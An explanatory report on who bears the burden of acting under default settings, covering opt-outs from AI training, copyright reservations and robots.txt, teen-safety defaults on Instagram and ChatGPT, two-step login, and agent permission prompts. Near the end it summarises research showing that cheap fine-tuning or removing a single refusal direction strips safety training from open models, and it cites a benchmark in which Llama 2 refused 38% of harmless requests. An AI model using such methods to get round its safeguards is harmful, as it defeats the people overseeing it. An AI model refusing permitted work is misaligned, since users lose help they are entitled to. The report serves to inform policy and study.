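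The signal works much like the "do not track" request that advertising companies ignored in 2012, except that companies covered by the Californian law have to obey it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state, including a claim that it had ignored the signal. From January 2027, another Californian law will require browser makers to offer such a setting. Some browsers, including Brave, already send the signal unless the user turns it off, so their users don't have to act.

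The signal would not currently help the woman who asked ChatGPT about her rash. It covers only the sale and sharing of her data, and a developer does neither when it trains its own model on its own users' chats. California could extend the signal to cover training. Developers would then have to treat it as an objection from the first conversation, before they had trained on any of her chats. But many people use chatbots through phone apps, so the law would also need to apply the signal to the whole account once a user had sent it from a browser.

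## Published works and who must reserve rights or ask permission

Copyright law determines whether AI developers must ask a novelist before copying her books or whether she must tell them not to. She can't opt out through an account setting, as someone who doesn't want a company to train on her chats may be able to, and many copies of her books are on websites that other people run.

Training involves copying, because a developer has to download a work before processing it, and copyright lets the owner forbid copying. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors have this right without registering or declaring anything. A developer therefore needs the owner's permission by default (opt-in), but an exception for training can let the developer use the work unless the owner objects (opt-out).

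### The European exception

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive contains such an exception. It covers text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital text and data to find things like patterns and trends. It works as follows:

1. The developer must have lawful access to the work.
2. It may then copy the work to mine it, for any purpose, including a commercial one, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains.
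3. It may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.
4. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online.

If an author reserves her rights, a developer needs a licence, which she can refuse or charge for. If she does nothing, developers may copy her work without paying her. A separate exception, in Article 3, lets research organisations mine works for scientific purposes, and rights holders can't opt out of it.

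Lawmakers wrote these rules before chatbots became popular, so it was unclear whether "mining" included training them. The EU's Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI, in which a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, is suing Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. He thinks Article 4 generally allows training (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The judges don't have to follow his advice and have not yet ruled. He also considered the training questions hypothetical, because nobody had shown that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and he warns that some of his views on such matters are provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

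The exception may not cover everything that happens in training. A Munich court held that it does not apply when a model memorises song lyrics, because the stored lyrics no longer serve any analysis (Mondaq, *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*).

Bersh argues in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* that requiring authors to declare a reservation to keep their rights imposes the kind of formality that the Berne Convention forbids. A defender of the requirement could reply that an author who reserves nothing still has her copyright against anyone who copies for purposes other than training. But if training is the use she cares about, she has lost the automatic protection that the treaty provides.

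### What counts as a reservation

The German photographer Robert Kneschke found out how uncertain this is. In 2021, LAION, a non-profit research group, downloaded one of his photos while building a dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs for training AI. The photo came from a picture agency whose website said in ordinary English that automated downloading was prohibited.

In 2024 a Hamburg court thought the reservation, written in ordinary language, was probably valid. The appeal court disagreed in December 2025. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the appeal judges did not consider ordinary language machine-readable by the standards of 2021. Kneschke would have lost anyway, because the judges also found that LAION could use the research exception. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice,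 according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

Courts elsewhere have also disagreed about how rights must be reserved. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* describes a Dutch ruling that software must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice, and a Danish ruling that a ban written into a website's public data policy was enough. Neither case was about AI training.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar would accept several methods, including robots.txt (a file of instructions for automated visitors) and Google-Extended (Google's control for training). Even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can reliably interpret it. That would help authors, since a company selling a model that can summarise contracts would struggle to argue that its software can't interpret "no AI training".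 But until the court rules, a cautious publisher has to use every method.

Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to let a chatbot reuse them (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). That part of his opinion covers articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. Developers may still train on articles unless the publisher has reserved its rights.

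### What the AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights reservations by copyright holders. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Recital 106, in the Act's explanatory introduction, extends the copyright duty to every developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

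A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable signals, including ones attached to the work itself. They also promise not to bypass paywalls, to avoid known piracy sites, and to give rights holders a contact for complaints.

These duties make reservations more useful, but rights holders still have to make them. It is also difficult to check whether a developer obeyed a reservation. Szpunar suggests that rights holders use the published summaries, but the official template requires large developers to name only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took, so a novelist's personal site is unlikely to be listed.

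### Fair use in the United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 4. A developer copies first and has to prove fair use only if a copyright owner sues. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer took, and the effect on the market for it. The owner of an American work must register it before suing.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on training with books. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying and scanning printed books. Under his ruling, a developer must obtain a book lawfully but doesn't need the author's permission to train on it.

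Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but wrote that training on books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The authors lost largely because they offered too little evidence that Meta's model harmed sales of their books. Meta formally had to prove fair use, but in practice the authors also needed evidence about a market that a new technology was only beginning to affect.

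Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company had stored over 7 million pirated books. The settlement covered only about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each. Some of the 7 million files were duplicates, but the settlement also excluded books that nobody had registered in time with the US Copyright Office. Rights holders who ignored the settlement notices lost their right to sue over those copies, and they received no money unless someone else claimed for the book. Payment therefore required both a registration and a claim, and many foreign authors had never had a reason to register.

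On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the developer ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a rival search tool. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence because the two companies were competitors, and ROSS then got the material through a contractor. The court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) goes too far in presenting the ruling as ending fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. The case does show a drawback of requiring permission, since an owner can refuse it to keep out a competitor.

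Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and waited more than six years for that decision. Few novelists could pay for a case that long. In September 2026, the US Justice Department told a New York court hearing publishers' claims against OpenAI that training is fair use, according to Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*.

If an author does nothing, a developer can train on her book in both Europe and the United States. In Europe, she can prevent the copying with little effort if she objects early and in the right form. In the United States, nothing she writes guarantees this, but a court can award her money afterwards even if she never objected.

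### The British proposal

United Kingdom law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a developer that copies works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception for commercial training, modelled on the European rule. The proposal would let rights holders opt out and require developers to disclose what they had used.

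Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against the opt-out plan. The government received more than 11,500 responses, and in December 2025 it reported that only 3% of those who used its online survey supported the plan, while 88% wanted developers to get a licence in every case. People chose whether to respond, and creators had the most reason to, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they do show that the people who would have had to opt out overwhelmingly rejected the plan.

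In March 2026 the government told Parliament that an exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred approach, without choosing a replacement. The existing opt-in rule therefore remains, but a developer can avoid it by training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its main training claim against Stability AI, a London company, during a 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

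### What robots.txt can and can't do

Most reservations online use robots.txt, which dates from 1994. A site owner puts the file at the top level of the site, and it lists which crawlers may visit which pages. To keep out GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, the owner writes two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash in a robots.txt rule such as "Disallow: /" covers the whole site. The file works only if the crawler reads and obeys it. An owner who wants to stop 20 developers also has to know the names of all their crawlers and add new ones as they appear.

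A website's instructions to crawlers apply only to its own pages, not to copies of the same work elsewhere. If a novelist blocks crawlers on her own site, they can still find her short story on a magazine's site, a fan's blog or a pirate library, each of which has its own instructions or none. Someone may also have saved the page before she blocked crawlers. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has collected copies of web pages for years, and many developers have trained on them.

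Labels inside the work solve part of this problem. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* describes labels in an image file that stay with it when someone copies or shares it. But websites often strip them from uploaded pictures, and a printed novel has no such label when someone scans it.

Other projects try to make the message clearer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has drafted a way to attach a preference such as "no AI training" to each page a server sends (*AI Preference Attachment*, 2025). Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, lets site owners state separate preferences for search, training and use in AI answers. Under its system, stating no preference neither grants nor refuses permission. A European court would still treat that silence as permission to train, because a technical standard can't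 change the law.

### The shared opt-out of October 2026

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single instruction for AI training. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes that site owners write one robots.txt entry for AI training instead of a separate entry for each company's crawler. The entry can cover the whole site, with exceptions such as a page of press releases.

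The new signal will save site owners work, but even those who have already opted out must first act again. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that an existing rule addressed to all crawlers doesn't count as the new signal, so a site that already blocks all crawlers must still add it. Microsoft is also retiring its old opt-out method. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites relying on that method will lose their opt-out on March 1, 2027 unless they switch. An owner who objected years ago and doesn't follow technical news could unknowingly permit training again.

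Microsoft will start obeying the signal on February 1, 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year. OpenAI and Anthropic have not given dates. At Google, the signal will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, though it won't affect search rankings. A newspaper that wants readers to find it through Gemini would therefore lose visitors by using the signal. Schrepel (2026) raises this kind of problem in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He thinks Szpunar's opinion assumes that publishers can bargain, although no competition authority has found that they can.

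In *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR objects that the draft treats training as allowed unless a publisher refuses. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive notes that the four firms haven't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. Meta has not committed to the signal.

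### Blocking crawlers by default

In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites that joined its service, with an option for owners to let them in. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, so the new default shifted the burden of acting from site owners to AI developers on a large scale. On those new sites, a developer must now persuade the owner to allow its crawler. Cloudflare refuses the crawler's requests at its own servers, so the block doesn't depend on developers complying voluntarily.

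A new Cloudflare customer who ignores the setting is now protected, but existing customers still had to turn the block on. Cloudflare has a reason to keep the default, because it launched a system for charging crawlers the same day it introduced the default. In the overdraft case, by contrast, the banks that ran the sign-up screen gained when customers switched away from the default. A crawler that passes as an ordinary browser can still get through the block, and the novelist benefits only where the site's owner uses it.

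### How often crawlers obey

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, tested whether crawlers follow robots.txt by changing the file on one busy university website every two weeks. The first version allowed nearly everything, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third limited most crawlers to one part of the site, and the fourth told most to stay out.

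Under the strictest version, an obedient crawler should have requested only the robots.txt file, so the team measured what share of each crawler's requests were for that file. The share was 100% for GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's crawler. It was 3% for Bytespider, whose owner ByteDance, which also owns TikTok, had not promised to obey. Apple had promised, but the share for its crawler was 4%. For browsers run without a screen, which scrapers often use to hide what they are, it was 1%.

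The average across all types of crawler was 26%, compared with 62% for the request to slow down. Fifteen of the 47 crawlers in the strictest test never fetched the file.

These results come from one site in early 2025, and some low scores may come from impostors using a well-known crawler's name. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them, scored 100% in the Duke test, but OpenAI has since stopped promising that the crawler will obey robots.txt, according to *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

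Abu-Fadel cites newer data from ScalePost, which tracks crawlers, showing that only 0.15% of about a billion requests from the four companies in a month were for robots.txt. The percentage is low mostly because the crawlers fetched so many other pages. It still amounts to 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for each of the 50 or so publisher properties in the data, and a crawler needs to read the file only about once a day.

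So the big developers' own training crawlers seem to respect a clear refusal. Scrapers that don't identify themselves are a greater risk to authors, especially if they sell what they collect to developers.

### 800 settings or one licence

Suppose a novelist's work appears in 40 places online and 20 developers might train on it. If every developer has its own opt-out setting for each place, keeping her work out of training takes 40 × 20 = 800 settings. At five minutes each, that is about 67 hours. She probably controls only two of the 40 sites, so for the other 38 she also has to persuade someone else to act.

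| Arrangement | What the author must arrange | What the 20 developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| A separate control for each developer | 800 settings, 760 of them on other people's sites | Obey the settings |
| One shared signal | 40 settings, 38 of them on other people's sites | Obey the signals |
| A registry of works | 1 entry | Check their data against the registry |
| A licensing body | 1 membership | Agree 20 licences |

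With 100,000 authors in her position, the first arrangement needs 80 million settings. A licensing body needs 100,000 memberships but still only 20 licences, because each developer asks once for permission covering every author. In Calabresi's terms, the developers and the licensing body can clearly act at lower cost.

The count leaves out the work of recognising copies. A developer checking its data against a registry has to notice that a page on a fan's blog contains the novelist's third chapter. Software can match long passages of text quite easily, but it has more trouble with translations or heavily edited pictures. Developers already have many of the tools for this work because they search their data for duplicates, whereas the novelist can't search the developers' data at all.

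### Whether developers could license millions of works

Developers argue that asking every owner for permission is impossible. LAION's dataset has 5.85 billion images, and spending just one minute finding and contacting the owner of each would take 97.5 million hours, or nearly 49,000 years of full-time work. Many owners would be unknown or wouldn't reply.

In *The Battle for Data*, a study funded by Meta, Biga (2026) calls the need to license every piece of content a major barrier. He warns that countries with strict rules may miss out on models that understand their language and culture. He prefers the European opt-out as a compromise, provided that rights holders reserve their rights in a standard machine-readable form. He also notes that copyright still applies to what a finished model produces. Licence fees could also favour the richest companies, since a university or a small developer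 can't pay what Google can.

Payments to individual owners could also cost more to send than they are worth. If a developer offered a hypothetical $100 million for LAION's images, the payment would be less than two cents per image.

Collective licensing can remove much of the burden of asking permission for each work. Organisations that represent songwriters already collect fees from thousands of bars and radio stations, so neither side has to negotiate song by song. In September 2025, Sweden's STIM launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' music. *Licensing works for AI* (2026) examines whether the practices Nordic organisations have already adopted comply with the EU's rules for such bodies.

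Nordic law also allows extended collective licences, which let an organisation that represents many authors in a field license the work of everyone in it, including authors who never joined. Those authors must still opt out if they object, but if they do nothing they keep a right to claim payment, which Article 4 doesn't give them.

A law could also guarantee payment while leaving the decision about use to someone else. Belgium gives authors and performers a right, which they can't sign away, to payment from some streaming and sharing services, and organisations collect it for them. In a case that isn't about AI training, Advocate General Szpunar accepted the principle but found that some details of the Belgian law breach EU law, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). He added that rights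 holders must remain free to allow use without charge.

The evidence on registries is more limited. By March 2023, artists and image platforms had used a registry run by the company Spawning to withdraw about 80 million images from training for a version of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. This shows that a registry can handle objections in bulk, but only developers that had agreed to take part had to honour them. Even a registry that every developer had to check would miss authors who had never heard of it. The technology industry is also wary of official opt-out systems. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, argues that the European Commission should support international standards instead of imposing methods that may not work.

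Few authors and site owners are likely to opt out unless it is part of somebody's job. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study of web text used for training, in which restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in April 2023 and just over 5% a year later. By then they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. It is more likely that many owners of neglected sites never considered opting out than that they object less.

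The best default therefore depends on whether developers have somebody to ask for permission. Requiring a licence would be manageable for developers using books, recorded music and news, where most owners are known and organisations can represent them. For billions of anonymous web pages and snapshots, the same requirement would amount to a ban on using them, so an opt-out attached to the work instead of the website would be more practical.

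## Safety features that are on unless someone turns them off

A built-in safety feature stays on by default, so anyone who wants less protection has to act. By contrast, a novelist who wants to keep her books out of AI training usually has to act herself. How well a safety feature protects people depends partly on who can turn it off.

### Who controls the switch

Instagram automatically gives teenagers a restricted Teen Account, but some of its restrictions are harder to remove than others. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts* states that the company always hides some content from teenagers, so no one can turn that restriction off. The accounts are also private by default, so strangers can't see what a teenager posts. A 15-year-old needs a parent's permission to change that, while a 17-year-old can make her account public unless her parents supervise it. But even a 17-year-old needs a parent's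 permission to leave the setting that limits her to content suitable for ages 13 and up, according to Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*.

Sometimes a business controls the safety settings. When a company builds an app on an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts, Microsoft's filters for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content are on from the start. According to Microsoft's documentation, the company can make them stricter or looser. The app's users may never learn which it chose.

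Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asks by default before it edits a file or runs a command that could change something, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user can tell it to stop asking.

### The same reminder as an offer and as a default

Instagram has tried a safety feature both off and on by default. In 2021 it introduced Take a Break, which suggests a ten-minute pause after a long session, and teenagers had to turn it on themselves. An internal document put use at 1.8% of teenagers at one point, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The document came out in August 2026, when four US states took Meta to trial. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told the jury that his team had found fewer than 0.165% of teenage users turned the reminder on and then took the break, The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen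 safety tool on by default* reports. The second figure is probably lower partly because it leaves out people who ignored the reminder.

Meta had published a much more flattering number in 2021, when Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, wrote that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. That can be true even if only 2% of teenagers ever set one, and Volichenko agreed in court that the statement was accurate.

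Volichenko's team had argued for turning the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers. He testified that Meta refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) explains that these metrics track how long and how often people use Meta's products. Willis found that banks with a motive to defeat a protective default often did so. Volichenko's account suggests that the same motive can stop a company from setting such a default at all.

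Mosseri testified that few teenagers knew of the reminder, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in landmark trial*. If so, the low take-up can't show how many would have wanted it. Meta turned the reminder on by default for teenagers in late 2024, after the states sued.

### Why so many teenagers stay in Teen Accounts

Meta reported in 2025 that 97% of Teen Accounts users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. According to a footnote, the figure covers only the United States.

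This doesn't measure how well a default holds by itself, because these teenagers can't loosen the settings alone. Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) explains that a teenager who wants permission must first set up parental supervision, which links her account to a parent's. So a 14-year-old who wants a public account has to raise the subject at home, then get a parent to link accounts and approve the change.

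Families must opt in to supervision, and few have. The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had it on at the end of 2022. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) later reported that the number of supervised US teenagers had more than doubled in a year. But Meta gave no starting figure, so the increase doesn't show what share of teenagers is now supervised.

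The low take-up of supervision helps explain the high figure for Teen Accounts. When parents do nothing, optional controls stay off, but restrictions that require their permission to lift stay on.

Most teenagers also stayed in the newer content setting, which Meta introduced in four countries in October 2025. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that nine out of ten had remained in it by June. Some of those who left may have moved to a stricter setting, which parents can choose. These percentages don't measure how many teenagers avoided the restrictions by giving a false age or using someone else's account.

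### From reminders to blocks

Instagram's Teen Accounts currently remind teenagers to close the app after 60 minutes a day, but they can ignore the reminder. Meta has agreed to stricter limits in its settlement with the states. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for under-18s and a block between midnight and 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. The judge signed the agreement on August 26, 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes.

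Accounts of Meta's settlement with the states differ on like counts. The attorney general describes a ban on showing them to under-18s, whereas Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* describes hiding them as a default, which would mean somebody can turn them back on. The states had alleged that Meta declined to hide like counts by default after estimating that hiding them would cost it 1% of its advertising revenue.

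The agreement also addresses the problem that a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok. Platformer reports that Meta must keep the time limit for five years, but if YouTube and TikTok adopt the same restrictions, the limit lasts ten years and tightens to one hour per app. Meta has a commercial reason to want its competitors restricted too, but it is right that a limit on all three would be harder to get around.

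### Whether the protections work when they are on

Teenagers can leave every default setting on and still see what the defaults were supposed to hide. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), researchers used test accounts to try 47 of the 53 safety tools Instagram listed for teenagers. About 64% of them were no longer available, didn't work or were very easy to bypass, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. Fairplay's report came from the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, and organisations founded by bereaved parents.

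The findings come from critics of Meta, but Reuters confirmed some of them in its own tests. Instagram blocked searches for "skinny thighs", a phrase that accounts promoting eating disorders had used. Reuters still found forbidden content by entering simple variations of banned terms, Daily Sabah reported.

Meta's own evidence is more favourable. It asked Alice, an online safety company, to test the content setting introduced the following month. Alice found 68% less mature content in Teen Accounts than in a leading competitor's version for teenagers, and 96% less in the stricter setting. It also found that Instagram restricted videos of people riding on the outside of trains but not on the outside of cars. Meta then banned both for teenagers.

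Both results can be true. Alice compared Instagram with one rival, so Instagram would do well against a bad enough rival. The Fairplay report counted tools, so a rarely used control had the same weight as the filter on messages from strangers. Neither measured whether teenagers were harmed less.

In a survey by child advocacy groups, nearly 60% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 reported unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the previous six months, according to TIME (2025). Meta disputed the survey as biased. The survey can't show whether Teen Accounts helped, because there is no comparable figure from before they were introduced. But it does suggest that parents shouldn't take the 97% figure as a sign that the problem is solved.

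In an Ipsos poll for Meta, 94% of American parents called Teen Accounts helpful. If some of them feel safer than they should as a result, a default that works badly could leave a child worse off than if the parents knew there was no protection. Repeated outside testing would reduce this risk, and the settlement gives an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information.

### Chatbots that estimate a user's age

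OpenAI first made ChatGPT's protections for teenagers optional, then made them the default. Under the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, either the parent or the teenager had to invite the other to link accounts, and the other had to accept, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Parental Controls*. Linking turned on extra filters for the teenager. Windows Central's *OpenAI introduces parental controls* notes that the parent could turn these filters off but the teenager couldn't, and that ChatGPT told the parent if the teenager unlinked the accounts.

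Since August 2026, ChatGPT's protections for teenagers have applied without a parent having to turn them on. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically gives the teen version to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18. This version limits content about self-harm, eating disorders and sex, and encourages breaks. The chatbot is also not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

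The system will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 users are teenagers, and that it recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of the 900 adults for teenagers. The teen version then has 90 teenagers and 45 adults in it, so a third of its users don't belong there, and ten teenagers still have the adult version. If OpenAI makes the system more cautious, so that it catches 95% of teenagers but misjudges 10% of adults, five more teenagers get protection and another 45 adults lose access to the ordinary version. (These error rates are invented.)

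OpenAI promised to "default to the under-18 experience" when a user's age is uncertain, as quoted in Windows Report's *ChatGPT for Teens*. An adult placed in the wrong version can leave it by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). That puts the burden of acting on the adult. Age checks often involve a photo of one's face or an identity document, so a person who asks a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner may prefer a restricted chatbot to giving up their anonymity.

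Meta's experience shows that the errors can be hard to foresee. The company first required teenagers to verify their age if they tried to use an account with an adult's birthday. This locked out some parents who shared a device with their children, so Meta dropped the measure and began developing technology to find teenagers' accounts instead.

Some of ChatGPT's protections are still optional. Only parents who have linked accounts with their child can set quiet hours or receive a warning when OpenAI thinks the child is in serious danger. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many families have linked accounts, and Instagram's record suggests the number may be low. One argument for keeping these warnings optional is that a teenager may be in danger from a parent, or may need to talk about something they can't yet discuss at home. Even with linked accounts, parents can't read the chats.

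There is little independent evidence on how well ChatGPT's protections work. The Family Online Safety Institute tested the earlier controls with a simulated teen account in November 2025, nine months before the current version. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the institute found weaknesses in age checks, delays before settings took effect, and exposure to risky content. OpenAI now publishes its own test results for under-18s, which are useful but can't replace independent testing.

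Meta chose a weaker arrangement for its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenager's one-on-one chats with these characters. The option would not benefit teenagers whose parents never opened the controls.

### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and it combines mandatory rules with a default. A company may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which must include referring users to crisis services. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to an AI and take reasonable measures against sexually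 explicit material.

By default, the chatbot must remind minors at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. This is a light requirement, since a 14-year-old who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening might never see the message. Under its settlement, Meta will prompt teenagers on Instagram every 15 minutes to take a break.

A more serious weakness is that the requirement applies only if the company *knows* the user is a minor. A company that never tries to find out may have fewer duties than one that checks, which is the opposite of how a penalty default works. New York's law, in force since November 2025, avoids this problem by requiring similar reminders for users of all ages. Adults see messages they don't need, but nobody has to prove their age to get or avoid them.

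### Two-step login

Account security provides the most encouraging evidence for protective defaults. Two-step login requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code on the user's phone, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. Few people turn it on when it is optional. In the second half of 2020, only 2.3% of active Twitter accounts used it, according to the company's transparency report.

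Google began turning on two-step login automatically in 2021. By February 2022 it had done this for more than 150 million people, and it reported that compromised accounts among them had fallen by 50%. GitHub went further and required two-step login for people who contribute code. About 95% of those who received the requirement in 2023 set it up.

In 2019, Microsoft began turning on a package of basic protections, including two-step login, for new business customers. In 2022 it reported that organisations with the package had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers overall.

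None of these was a randomised trial. Microsoft compared different organisations, and those with the default may have been less attractive targets. Google made a better comparison, of the same people before and after the change, but attacks could have declined for other reasons. Google also started with accounts that already had a suitable backup method, where the change was least likely to lock anyone out. Even so, a drop of half in such a large group is unlikely to be entirely a coincidence, and a simple mechanism explains it.

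Unlike a break reminder, requiring a code to sign in helps the company too. Stolen accounts produce spam and complaints, and Google loses little when a user spends ten seconds typing the code. Users don't want thieves in their accounts either, so the default has to overcome only forgetfulness and mild annoyance. A time limit on Instagram, by contrast, works against what both the company and many of its users want when the limit takes effect.

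### Filters that a business can relax

Developers let business customers adjust filters because no single setting suits everyone. A filter that blocks descriptions of violence makes sense for a homework app but not for a company that sorts reports of violent posts. Overcautious models can also refuse innocent requests. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) tested Meta's Llama 2, now an old model, on 250 safe questions that only sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. The model fully refused 38% of them.

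Microsoft's customers can adjust how strict the filters are, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn them off completely. This resembles what Ayres recommends for choices that could harm outsiders, because Microsoft can ask why a company wants no filter before it agrees, though this works only if Microsoft checks the answer.

Google set the opposite default for developers who use its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. According to its documentation, the adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content are off unless the developer turns them on, while protections against harms such as child sexual abuse material can't be adjusted. Even with the filters off, the models are trained to refuse some requests. But a small business that never reads the documentation gets an extra layer of filtering from Microsoft and not from Google.

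The business usually knows its users better than the developer does, which is a good reason to let it choose the safety settings. But it may lose customers when a chatbot refuses too much, and a loose setting may harm someone else, so the business shouldn't decide how the chatbot handles the most dangerous requests.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can no longer control whether its safety features stay on. Anyone can download the model and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this with less than $200 and a single graphics processor. The largest model they retrained then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two tests.

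Someone can turn off most of a chat model's refusals even without retraining it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open chat models and found that each one's refusals depended largely on one pattern in its internal calculations. Removing that pattern stopped most refusals and had little effect on the model's other abilities.

The safeguard still has some value, since many people will use the model as they downloaded it, and a curious teenager might not know how to change it. But once one person publishes an altered copy, a criminal can use that instead. Some developers also release separate filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which a business can run alongside an open model, but nobody has to install them.

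Publishing a model's weights has benefits, including for privacy, because a hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. But when a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to publish, it should assume that some users will run it without safeguards.

### Agents that ask before acting

An AI agent carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, so a mistake can delete files or send an email to the wrong person. The most common protection is to ask the user first. By default, the agent does not act until the user agrees, and each prompt requires the user to make an active choice.

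Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands in a row has less and less reason to read the next one. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports that brain scans showed a large drop in visual processing as early as the second time people saw the same security warning.

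Many users eventually turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still paying attention. Many seem to have switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That works for mistakes they can undo, but not for ones they can't, such as deleting a database.

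Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a week and one of those actions would do serious damage. At ten seconds each, reading every request properly takes about 33 minutes a week. If the user gets tired of this and properly reads only one in ten, she has a 10% chance of catching the dangerous one. Adding more prompts would probably make her read even fewer.

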